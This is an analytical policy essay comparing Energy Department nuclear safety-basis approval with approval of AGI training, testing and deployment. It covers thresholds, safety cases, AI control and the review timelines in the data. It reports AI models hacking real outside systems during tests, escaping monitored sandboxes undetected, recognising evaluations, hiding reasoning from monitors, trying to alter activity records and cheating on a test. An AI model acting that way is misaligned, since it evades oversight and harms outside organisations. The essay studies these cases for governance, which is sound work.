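Training compute is much less closely tied to harm than a radioactive inventory is. A curie of strontium-90 is as dangerous this year as last year, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched two years later by one trained with about one-eighth as many, well below California's threshold.

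A training compute total also leaves out much of what can improve a model after training. A model can do better if it has longer to reason about each question, or if a developer connects it to software tools. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can also pass much of a large model's ability to a small one with a fraction of the compute. Like splitting an inventory of radioactive material between buildings, this can keep each model's training total modest even when the two together produce a dangerous capability.

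Regulators have closed some of these gaps. California counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models also count computing spent on generating artificial training data. Under those guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model is generally treated as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computing. That gives the EU a numerical test for something like a major modification, although it would miss a change that used little computing but made a model much more dangerous.

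Researchers disagree about how much regulators should rely on compute thresholds. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defended them as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer study, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. The nuclear system supports this more limited use, since its first calculation is a quick screen that a fuller analysis can revise. In the EU, a provider can likewise argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such risk.

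A government AGI program would have only one or a few developers to watch, so it could set its threshold relative to their earlier work. Officials might require approval for any training run substantially larger than the last one they approved. If each run were instead compared with the previous run, approved or not, a contractor could increase the computing by 30 percent ten times in a row, almost fourteenfold in total, without ever crossing a 50 percent threshold.

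### Capability thresholds in company policies

Company frameworks are closer to hazard categories because they start from the harm a model could help cause. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new routes to such harm. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

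These thresholds don't cover any danger that the company has not listed. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of its four risk categories, but the 2025 version dropped it and left it to other policies. The change resembles the department's removal of the hazard table, except that OpenAI did not have to publish a proposal or answer objections first.

Capability is also harder to measure than radioactivity. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, or the model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could no longer rule that out. An approval rule could similarly require review unless the contractor shows that a model is below the threshold.

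The nuclear practice of ignoring safeguards when assigning a category applies directly to AGI models. Testers would measure what a model can do with its refusal training and filters removed, and officials would then judge during sign-off whether those protections were good enough. If the contractor tested only the protected version, the safeguards could exempt the model from review even though no official had examined them.

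Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, so a program would need a computing threshold to decide which training runs require approval, and capability thresholds for later decisions.

### Four points at which approval could apply

An official could be asked to approve four separate activities, with more evidence available at each stage:

| Activity | Evidence available beforehand | Main danger without review |
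|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Forecasts, results from smaller models, security plans | Theft of the model, or abilities nobody prepared for |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Early results and the design of the test environment | The model acts on real systems |
| Internal deployment | Completed tests | The model damages or subverts the developer's own systems |
| External deployment | Completed tests and experience of internal use | Outsiders misuse the model, or it fails at large scale |

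Most public debate concerns external deployment. The Energy Department requires approval for category 1 nuclear facilities, where an accident could cause significant harm off-site, and also for categories 2 and 3, where the significant harm would fall on people at the site. An AGI rule that covered only public release would be like requiring approval for category 1 and exempting the other two.

An AI developer's containment can also fail during testing. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told the exercise was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package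 to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but it judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

Other developers had similar failures. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed one (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

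A sign-off limited to public release would not have covered any of these tests. The way a developer ran an experiment exposed the outside organizations, and would have done so even if the developer had never planned to sell the model. Testing for dangerous capabilities is itself hazardous, since it involves asking a model to do harmful things, often with some of its safeguards removed.

Prior approval would not necessarily have prevented the incidents. An official who read a plan describing an isolated network might have signed it without discovering the connection, so someone would also have had to inspect the network. Requiring separate approval for every test would also delay the evidence that officials need to judge deployment. In the nuclear system, officials avoid this kind of delay by approving a facility and its operating limits, and the contractor can then do many different jobs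 within those limits. Officials in an AGI program could likewise approve a test environment once, with limits on its outside connections and on the models allowed inside, and let the contractor run tests there without seeking approval for each one.

Internal deployment needs separate approval because the test environment's limits no longer apply once employees start using the model for ordinary work. The model may then write code for the company's systems, including the software that monitors it or trains its successor. California's law requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't have to wait for a response before using the model.

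## Writing the safety analysis for a plant and for an AI model

Once an activity at a nuclear facility needs approval, the contractor has to write a documented safety analysis for the approving official to judge. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a safety case. A nuclear analysis ends with a calculated dose that officials can compare with a fixed number, but AI safety cases have no such number. Some of the evidence behind AI safety cases also became weaker during 2026.

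### From a list of hazards to a few accidents

A contractor may propose its own method of analysis for the Department of Energy (DOE) to approve, or use one that DOE has already accepted. DOE's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014), usually cited as DOE-STD-3009, describes the main accepted method for facilities other than reactors.

The contractor assembles a team of hazard analysts, process operators and engineers who know the facility's systems. The team lists every hazardous material and energy source, with its form, location and the largest quantity the facility will hold. They leave ordinary workplace dangers, such as hot surfaces and falling objects, to other safety rules unless one of them could start a release. For example, office wiring stays on the list if it could set fire to a room containing plutonium.

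The team then identifies events that could release each hazard, such as a fire, a spill, an earthquake or an aircraft crash. They estimate the harm from each event assuming the safeguards fail. DOE rates the harm to a member of the public as high at a dose of 25 rem or more, and moderate at 5 rem or more. For a worker 100 meters away, the thresholds are 100 and 25 rem. The team judges the danger to workers inside the building without a numerical threshold, because their dose depends heavily on where they are standing.

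DOE treats likelihood more roughly, sorting events into four classes that range from more than once in a hundred years to less than once in a million years. It does not require a probability calculation. If human error could start an accident, analysts generally have to assume that the error will happen during the facility's lifetime.

A contractor also may not dismiss an accident in its own process merely because the estimated chance is below one in a million a year. It may leave out an accident that is physically impossible, if the argument for this does not depend on the facility's own safety features, or one that would take a long series of unlikely human errors for which nobody would have a motive. DOE tells analysts to consider a wide range of motives, "short of intent to cause harm". Site security programs deal with sabotage separately. An AI analysis could not exclude intent to cause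 harm, since hostile users, and possibly the model itself, are among the main dangers.

This process produces many scenarios. The team groups those that the same controls would stop and analyzes the worst in each group in detail, as the bounding accident. DOE gives the example of a facility where four explosions are possible. Three are alike and require the same controls, so the largest can represent them. The fourth is slightly smaller but requires different controls, so the team must analyze it separately or it might overlook the need for them.

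### Calculating the dose

For each bounding accident, analysts calculate how much breathable material would leave the building, and then the dose to someone at the site boundary:

Release = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

Dose = release × dispersion factor × breathing rate × dose coefficient

The material at risk is the amount of material the accident could act on, and the damage ratio is the fraction of that material the accident actually affects. The airborne release fraction is the part of the affected material that becomes suspended in air. The respirable fraction is the part of that airborne material in particles small enough to inhale, up to about 10 micrometers across. The leak path factor is the fraction of those particles that escapes the building.

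The dispersion factor reflects how much the cloud thins before it reaches the boundary. Analysts generally calculate it from five years of local weather records, using conditions that spread the material less well than about 95 percent of those on record. They assume an adult stands at the most exposed point, normally for two hours. The breathing rate determines how much this person inhales, and the dose coefficient converts that amount into the dose the body would receive over the next 50 years.

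Suppose a contractor plans a building that will hold up to 10 kilograms of plutonium in solution, and the bounding accident is a fire that boils the liquid. (A separate analysis would cover the danger of a chain reaction.) The inventory and the last three inputs in this calculation are invented round numbers, while the release fraction comes from DOE's handbook of experimental data:

| Input | Value | Basis |
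|---|---|---|
| Material at risk | 10,000 grams | Largest planned inventory |
| Damage ratio | 1 | Default when no better value is justified |
| Airborne and respirable fractions, combined | 0.002 | Handbook value for boiling solutions |
| Leak path factor | 1 | Required when calculating without controls |
| **Release** | **20 grams** | |
| Dispersion factor | 0.001 seconds per cubic meter | Hypothetical |
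| Breathing rate | 0.0003 cubic meters per second | Hypothetical |
| Dose coefficient | 10 million rem per gram inhaled | Hypothetical |
| **Dose at the boundary** | **60 rem** | |

The person at the boundary inhales only six millionths of a gram but receives about a hundred times the average American's annual dose.

DOE compares the result with its evaluation guideline of 25 rem, a figure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had long used in judging reactor sites. DOE uses the guideline to decide which controls need the highest safety class, and therefore the strictest design and upkeep. The hypothetical building's dose is 60 rem, so it needs at least one such control. DOE does not treat 25 rem as an acceptable dose for the public.

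A staff review by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) gives leak path factors for filters at two working facilities. At the H-Canyon plant on the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the contractor credits a sand filter with removing 99.89 percent of airborne radioactive material, which leaves a leak path factor of 0.0011. The plutonium building at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has two stages of fine filters. Its contractor assumes that they capture 99.9 and 99.8 percent of what reaches them, so the combined factor is (1 − 0.999) × (1 − 0.998) = 0.000002.

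| Filtration in the hypothetical building | Leak path factor | Dose at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None working | 1 | 60 rem |
| Sand filter like Savannah River's | 0.0011 | 0.066 rem |
| Two stages like Livermore's | 0.000002 | 0.00012 rem |

These reductions depend on fans that pull the air through the filters. Livermore's analysis sets the leak path factor back to 1 if the room ventilation is unavailable. A fire that also cut the power to the fans could raise the hypothetical dose back to 60 rem.

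The result is just as sensitive to the release fraction. The handbook value for a solution that heats up without boiling is 0.00003, about one sixty-seventh of the value for boiling. With the lower value, the unfiltered dose falls to 0.9 rem and the building no longer needs a control of the highest class to protect the public. Checking the arithmetic would reveal no error in either version, so a federal reviewer has to ask why the liquid would not boil, as the Safety Board's staff did about a similar assumption at Los Alamos.

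### Turning controls into binding limits

The contractor next repeats the calculation with the controls working. "Crediting" a control means counting on it in this second calculation and accepting the requirements that keep it reliable. Controls in the highest class, called safety class, must bring the dose at the boundary below 25 rem. DOE wants the dose well below that limit but sets no figure. Controls in the next class, called safety significant, mainly protect workers. If the cloud in the example were three times as concentrated at a point 100 meters from the building, a worker there would receive 180 rem without a filter, and the contractor would have to bring that below 100 rem.

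To control hazards, DOE prefers equipment to rules that people must remember to follow, and it generally prefers features that work without power or moving parts. For confining radioactive material, however, it favors powered ventilation with filters, because it is hard to predict how much a building that relies on walls and closed doors will leak.

The contractor could also reduce the hazard itself by limiting the building to 4 kilograms of plutonium instead of 10, which would lower the unfiltered dose to 24 rem. Unlike most rules, an inventory limit is one that analysts may count even in the calculation without controls, because it defines what the building contains. But DOE treats any dose of 5 rem or more as close enough to the guideline to need a full accident analysis. To get below 5 rem, the contractor would have to hold no more than about 830 grams.

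The last step is to turn the analysis into binding technical safety requirements. In its appendix to the federal rule, DOE expects the contractor to define each safety system's purpose, what it must be able to do, and how to check that it can. For the hypothetical building, the requirements might cap the plutonium at 10 kilograms, call for a minimum number of running fans, and set a schedule for testing the filters. They would also specify what workers must do when a fan fails, and how quickly. If the contractor violates one of the most serious limits, known as safety limits, it needs DOE's permission to restart.

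Assumptions need the same protection as equipment. If the analysts assumed a small fire because the room contains little furniture, somebody has to keep more furniture out. Otherwise, even with every filter still working, the building can end up different from the one that officials approved.

### Safety cases for AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice of writing safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case has three parts: a claim that the system is safe enough for a particular use, an argument that breaks this claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each smaller claim. DOE's standard prescribes the steps of an analysis, whereas the writer of a safety case chooses the argument. An official reviewing a safety case therefore has to judge whether the argument is the right one and whether the evidence supports it.

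Researchers began adapting the idea to advanced AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they don't pose "unacceptable risks". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not cause one even if it could. The fourth type, for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust.

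*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for hacking. The developer identifies ways a model could help cause serious damage, chooses tasks to represent each one and tests the model on them. If the model does poorly, the results support the claim that it lacks the dangerous ability. This argument is the simplest to check, but it no longer holds once a model does well on the tests.

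The argument from safeguards, which researchers call control, can still apply to a capable model. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested safeguards by treating the model as an adversary. They had GPT-4 write code and try to hide flaws in it, and used a weaker, more trusted model and a small amount of human review to try to catch them. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues used this kind of test to argue that a hypothetical AI agent working inside the company that built it would not leak sensitive data.

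To support the claim, a "red team" of testers builds versions of the agent that try to steal data from a replica of its workplace, and the developer measures how often these versions succeed. The safety case then depends on three further claims: that the red team brought out the model's full ability to steal, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the test. The first claim resembles a bounding accident, and the second resembles the nuclear requirement to keep the facility as the analysis described it.

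The third argument, that the model would not choose to cause harm, has the least evidence behind it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues considered an AI research agent that could sabotage its developer's work by reporting false results. The developer would train it through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The safety case holds only if the agent becomes good at debating, this skill makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the work can tolerate a few errors. Nobody has shown that debating well makes a frontier model mostly honest.

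Most of this work consists of templates and imaginary examples, but developers have started to write similar documents about their own models. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

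Time may be another obstacle. Ryan Greenblatt, the lead researcher on *AI Control*, argued in a 2025 essay that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful systems arrive soon. A government program could withhold approval until it has the document, as DOE does, but it would then have to accept the delay.

### Which parts of the nuclear analysis carry over

Several steps have a workable AI counterpart:

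| Nuclear analysis | AI counterpart | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazardous materials | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and a list of the systems the model can reach | Partly: tests can miss abilities |
| Accident without controls | Tests with refusal training and filters removed | Well |
| Release fractions | None | No data convert an ability into an amount of harm |
| Leak path factor | Share of harmful attempts that get past containment and monitoring | Partly: it changes with the model |
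| Bounding accident | The worst a model could do with the access it has | Only for narrow uses |
| Evaluation guideline | None agreed | Missing |
| Technical safety requirements | Limits on tools, users and network access, and a rule that work stops if the monitor fails | Well, if a law or contract makes them binding |

Methods for listing hazards transfer fairly easily to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), for instance, applies an engineering technique for finding failures in how the parts of a system, including its human operators, control one another. OpenAI also matches its safeguards to each stage of work, as nuclear facilities do. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxes (isolated computing environments) for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for external release.

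The release fractions are much harder to replace. An engineer can boil a plutonium solution, measure how much becomes airborne and expect another laboratory to get a similar answer. Capability tests measure what an AI model can do, but the harm that results also depends on other people's decisions. A model that can find software flaws might help thousands of attackers or none, and defenders might use the same model to repair the flaws first.

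Leak path factors have a closer match in the failure rates of monitors, but multiplying failure rates is riskier. If one monitor catches 99.9 percent of harmful actions and a second catches 99.8 percent, the Livermore formula gives a combined failure rate of two in a million. That is correct only if the second monitor also catches 99.8 percent of the actions that the first one missed. If both have the same blind spot, the second could miss everything the first missed, and the combined failure rate would be one in a thousand, 500 times higher. Unlike a particle of plutonium, a model that is trying to avoid detection may look for such a blind spot.

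The bounding accident depends on a physical limit. However bad the hypothetical fire, the building cannot release more than the 10 kilograms of plutonium inside it. A model has no comparable inventory to limit the harm it could do, but a developer can set a limit for a particular use by restricting the model's access. An agent that can read one database and has no outside connection can do only limited damage. The worst case for a general-purpose agent with internet access is much harder to specify.

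DOE chose 25 rem as its guideline, and a government could in principle choose a figure for AI too. It would first need a unit of harm that testers can estimate for one model in one use. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm with examples such as thousands of deaths. That definition identifies which capabilities worry the company, but not how small the chance of such harm must be before a release is acceptable. Without such a figure, two officials could agree on every fact in a safety case and still reach opposite decisions.

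### Tests that are losing force

All the AI arguments rely on testing a model or on having people or software monitor what it does, and both methods became less informative in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, uses "monitorability" to mean how well overseers can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier model monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans.

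Written reasoning looked like an unusually good source of evidence because a monitor can search it for plans to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in such monitoring alongside other methods, but warned that it might be fragile. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to map how oversight could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had results from AISI's own tests showing that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

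*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports on a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. When a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down, a monitor has less to read.

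AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to do this, the result shows their ability to hide reasoning, not how often they do so in ordinary use.

Another experiment comes close to measuring a leak path factor. The institute had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The same sandbox leaked at least three times as much with the newer model, so a contractor could not reuse the old figure in a new safety case.

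The 45 percent figure comes from AISI's test of a prerelease version with its safeguards turned off, and it excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those runs, about 16 percent ended in an undetected escape. The higher figure suits an analysis without controls, because refusing is itself one of the protections. Comparing it with the lower figure shows how much difference refusal made in this test. A safety case would have to state which figure it uses. The monitor worked much better against complicated plans, catching nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

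Evaluation awareness is a different problem, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. These observations don't prove that either model changed its behavior as a result, but AISI found that models sometimes do behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

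Test recognition directly weakens two of the arguments. If a model can recognize a capability test, a low score might mean that it held back, so the inability argument needs extra evidence that it was trying. Good behavior in a recognizable test is also weak evidence that the model can be trusted when it believes nobody is checking. The control argument is less affected because it assumes a hostile model from the start, but it relies heavily on monitors, so the loss of readable reasoning weakens it more than the others. A nuclear filter has neither problem, because it captures dust the same way whether or not an inspector is present.

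Tests can also go wrong through simple mistakes, as when AISI made one hacking test impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to cheat by getting into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases.

Developers report the same trend as AISI. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and OpenAI reported a marked fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their own activity, although these attempts were still visible in their reasoning. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

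OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down as their basic ability to predict text improves, and that reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, even though monitorability is a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases. Since the same training makes models more capable, a program that scales quickly should expect its monitoring evidence to weaken at each step.

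### Conservative bounds when the data are poor

Defenders of AI safety cases can reply that nuclear analysts also began with poor data and assumed the worst, as they still do when data are lacking. If a contractor cannot justify a damage ratio, it must use 1. If it has no representative weather records, it may assume still, stable air that barely disperses the released material. DOE asks for more justification the further an input departs from its default, so better evidence lets the contractor use a less severe assumption.

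Gaps remain in the data even after decades of experiments. The handbook's release fractions come mostly from tests of one kind of stress at a time, but an earthquake might spill a solution and then set fire to it. For one type of plutonium solution, the fraction is 0.0001 for a spill and 0.00003 for a fire, so counting both raises the release by 30% over the spill alone. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff wanted Los Alamos to combine the fractions, but laboratory and federal officials there saw no technical basis for it because the experiments had not tested the two together. DOE took 20 years to replace the first version of its standard. DOE (2026) attributes the revision to lessons learned from using the old version and to a recommendation from the Safety Board.

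The contractor for the hypothetical building could still get approval if nobody had ever measured how much of a boiling solution becomes airborne, but it would have to pay for better filters. The analysts would have to assume that all of the solution becomes airborne, which would raise the unfiltered dose from 60 to 30,000 rem. The Savannah River sand filter would reduce that to 33 rem, which is still above the guideline. Two filter stages like Livermore's would reduce it to 0.06 rem.

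An AI developer could likewise assume that the model has every ability that tests have not convincingly ruled out, that it will try to cause harm at every opportunity, and that a monitor catches nothing until a red team has failed to get past it. The developer would then have to rely on controls that work without the model's cooperation, such as a network with no outside connection or an account that cannot alter important files. The model would gain little by recognizing a test, because the safety argument would no longer depend on its good behavior.

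This approach suits narrow uses best, such as a model analyzing scientific data on an isolated computer while an expert checks the results. Even there, the official would have to consider whether the model could mislead the expert. The approach helps much less with the deployments that developers most want. A company-wide coding agent or a public assistant is valuable because it can reach many systems or many people, so cutting off that access to limit the worst case would also remove the use the developer wants approved.

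## The federal review: who does it, how long it takes and how often it refuses

After a contractor submits a safety basis, a team of federal reviewers examines it and advises the approval authority whether to sign. The team follows the Department of Energy's *Review and Approval of Nuclear Facility Safety Basis and Safety Design Basis Documents* (DOE-STD-1104, 2016). Approval of a routine change to an existing facility typically takes a little over two months. The department's main statistics on these changes list no refusals, but other records show that officials at Los Alamos sent back about one submittal in five.

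### The reviewers and the official who signs

The same official usually oversees both the preparation of the safety basis and its approval, so DOE-STD-1104 has the official appoint a separate review team. The team's leader must have had no responsibility for preparing the documents and must understand both safety analysis and the facility's operations. The Department of Energy acknowledges that it cannot completely separate preparation from approval.

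A simple change may need only one reviewer. When a team reviews something complex, such as a new facility, at least one member must be a qualified nuclear safety specialist. Others may know the plant's operations, its safety equipment or its software. A field office that is short of reviewers can borrow them from headquarters or another field office. Some offices also hire contractors, who by law can only advise.

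The contractor under review helps plan the schedule, briefs the team and shows reviewers around the building. But reviewers may not give it informal instructions, because contractors tend to treat any remark from a reviewer as a condition of approval. If reviewers started drafting the analysis through such remarks, they would end up judging their own work.

The head of the responsible headquarters program can delegate approval to a field office's top manager or that manager's deputy. Delegating it lower requires the agreement of a central technical authority, a senior official who oversees nuclear safety requirements across the program. Each delegation has stated limits and a fixed duration, and the department reviews it every two years.

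If a contractor wants to change an existing facility's safety basis, and no workable control would keep an accident's dose at the site boundary below 25 rem, the program head must decide personally and cannot delegate the decision to the field. The program head must also get the central technical authority's agreement and consult the department's safety office. An AGI program could use the same rule for a model whose safeguards fall short of the required standard, so that a local manager could not accept the extra risk alone.

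The Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2026), an order signed in August, still requires officials to follow DOE-STD-1104, but it lets the approval authority accept alternatives to listed technical standards, including DOE-STD-1104. The approval authority also decides requests for exemptions from the order, within 14 days of receiving a substantially complete request. An official under schedule pressure could therefore relax some of the rules that govern their own review.

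### Comments, conditions and rejection

The team first checks that the contractor has described the site and the work in enough detail to judge the rest of the analysis. If the facility will cut up spent fuel, for example, an analysis that covers only storing it is unacceptable. Reviewers then concentrate on the hazards and accidents, and check that each control in the analysis also appears in the technical safety requirements. They may walk through the building or repeat a calculation where the risk is high or the original looks doubtful, but they do not normally redo the whole analysis.

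The department tightened the rules on comments because reviewers used to send many without technical reasons, and the contractor had to resolve them all, even when they contradicted one another. A reviewer who calls an issue significant should now explain how it would affect the safety basis if left unfixed. The team leader decides which issues to send to the contractor, and the contractor answers in writing. If the reviewer does not reply to that answer in time, the leader may treat the issue as settled.

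A reviewer or the contractor can appeal to the approval authority, whose decision is final. The department can approve a safety basis even if a reviewer has recommended against it. The review team leader must record dissenting views, and an employee who still objects can use a separate departmental process for differing professional opinions. These protections matter more in AI, where experts disagree about basic questions such as whether good test results show that a model is trustworthy.

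The approval authority can attach conditions when it approves a safety basis. If a required fire barrier is not yet in place, for instance, the contractor might have to post someone to watch for fires until it is. Every condition needs a closing date or milestone. Officials should not use conditions to approve a fundamentally flawed analysis, and a long list of conditions is a sign that the document should be returned to the contractor.

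Federal officials may have to press a contractor to meet a condition of approval. *Los Alamos Activity Report for Week Ending September 24, 2021* (Gutowski, 2021), a memo by the Safety Board's resident inspector, describes a dispute over wording. In May, officials had approved a procedure on condition that the contractor describe its handling of new information as part of the process for unreviewed safety questions. The contractor's revision described it as "associated with" that process, and officials had to consider whether this met the condition.

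DOE-STD-1104 also lists faults that rule out approval, including missing hazards, significant errors in the accident analysis, and too little information to show reasonable assurance of safety. The team is supposed to find such faults early and recommend that the approval authority return the document.

If the official approves, the safety evaluation report should focus particularly on new methods that someone might later question. Its summary should also discuss "major mission and project-related influences affecting the decision". In an AGI program, that would mean recording any influence that a rival's launch or a political deadline had on the approval.

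### How long approval takes

The best figures come from the Department of Energy's *Independent Review of Safety Basis Development Processes at Defense Nuclear Facilities* (2023). The Safety Board had asked for the review to find out what was preventing contractors from submitting high-quality safety documents every year and officials from approving them. The department's internal inspection office gathered data on 164 submittals for 18 safety analyses at six sites. Officials had approved 126 of them and were still reviewing 5. The other 33 needed no approval because the department had stopped requiring it for annual updates in 2020.

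For the 131 submittals that officials had approved or were still reviewing, the median review time was 68 days and the mean was 143. Officials approved 88 of them, or 67 percent, within four months. DOE-STD-1104 expects reviews of annual updates to take 90 to 120 days. Ten submittals took more than a year, and the longest took 1,327 days.

The department found that these times follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Most reviews are fairly short and a few are extremely long. The median and mean are enough to draw the whole curve, because their ratio depends only on the spread of the logarithms, σ:

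mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

Here the ratio is 143 ÷ 68 = 2.10, so σ is about 1.22. A time of 120 days is ln(120 ÷ 68) ÷ 1.22 = 0.47 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, and 68 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. The same calculation can be done for other times:

| | Log-normal curve | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within about four months | 68% | 67% |
| Longer than a year | 8% | 8% |
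| Submittals out of 131 taking 1,327 days or more | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 265 days | 211 days |

The curve fits well but somewhat overstates the spread. It shows why an average is a poor basis for a deadline. A program that allowed 120 days for every review would overrun on about a third of them. To be 90 percent sure of finishing, it would need to allow about 325 days. Only a quarter of these reviews would finish within 30 days, the longest period of early access to a new AI model under the executive order of June 2026. AI reviews need not follow the same curve, but a program with a fixed deadline would need a rule for slow cases, or the official would have to sign without finishing the review.

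The slowest ten submittals account for about 40 percent of total review time. Without them the mean falls to 92 days. The inspectors looked for a common cause and found none. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, one review lasted more than three years because the laboratory was adding a new capability and the reviewers were short of staff. Lawrence Livermore put all of a year's changes into a single submittal, so simple changes had to wait for difficult ones. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons, officials were handling changes to 17 safety documents while the plant's priorities and designs shifted.

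Some sites avoided these delays by keeping each change small and agreeing on a schedule early. Regular meetings can also help if someone records the decisions. Los Alamos held one every two weeks to set dates for submittals and approvals. When inspectors attended in 2017, the participants changed dates without recording the original dates or the reasons for the changes, so nobody could later measure the delay.

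A slow review of a change that the contractor has not yet made usually has little effect on safety, because the facility keeps operating under its old limits. Delay matters more when a new hazard is discovered, because the danger is already present during the review. According to the Department of Energy's *Assessment of the Development and Maintenance of Safety Bases at Los Alamos* (2018), officials there sometimes waited 6 to 12 months before raising significant concerns about whether the contractor had made such a hazard safe.

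### Mission need and document quality

The inspectors did not find that medium-quality submittals took longer to review than high-quality ones, and they had too few poor submittals to tell whether those did. They concluded that mission need was the main influence on review speed, and that every submittal they examined had been approved in time to support the work.

The evidence for this conclusion is thinner than the evidence on review times. The inspectors heard about mission need in interviews with federal and contractor staff, but did not score each submittal's urgency. Their data on quality came from the field offices, which rated the documents they had reviewed:

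| Site | Submittals | High | Medium | Low | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | 41 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Savannah River | 40 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Pantex | 38 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| Los Alamos | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Lawrence Livermore | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Pacific Northwest | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **164** | **67** | **27** | **8** | **62** |

Officials at Hanford gave seven of the eight low ratings, while officials at Savannah River rated 34 of their 39 graded documents high. Hanford's contractors may have written worse documents, or its officials may have been stricter. Nobody applied a common standard, so we cannot tell which from the ratings. Officials at Los Alamos did not rate any submittals, so the quality comparison leaves out a site with a long history of disputed submittals.

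The inspectors also excluded major modifications and new analyses written to the department's 2014 standard from the sample, because these take more effort and vary widely. But an AI developer's first safety case for a much more capable model would be more like these excluded cases than like a routine change.

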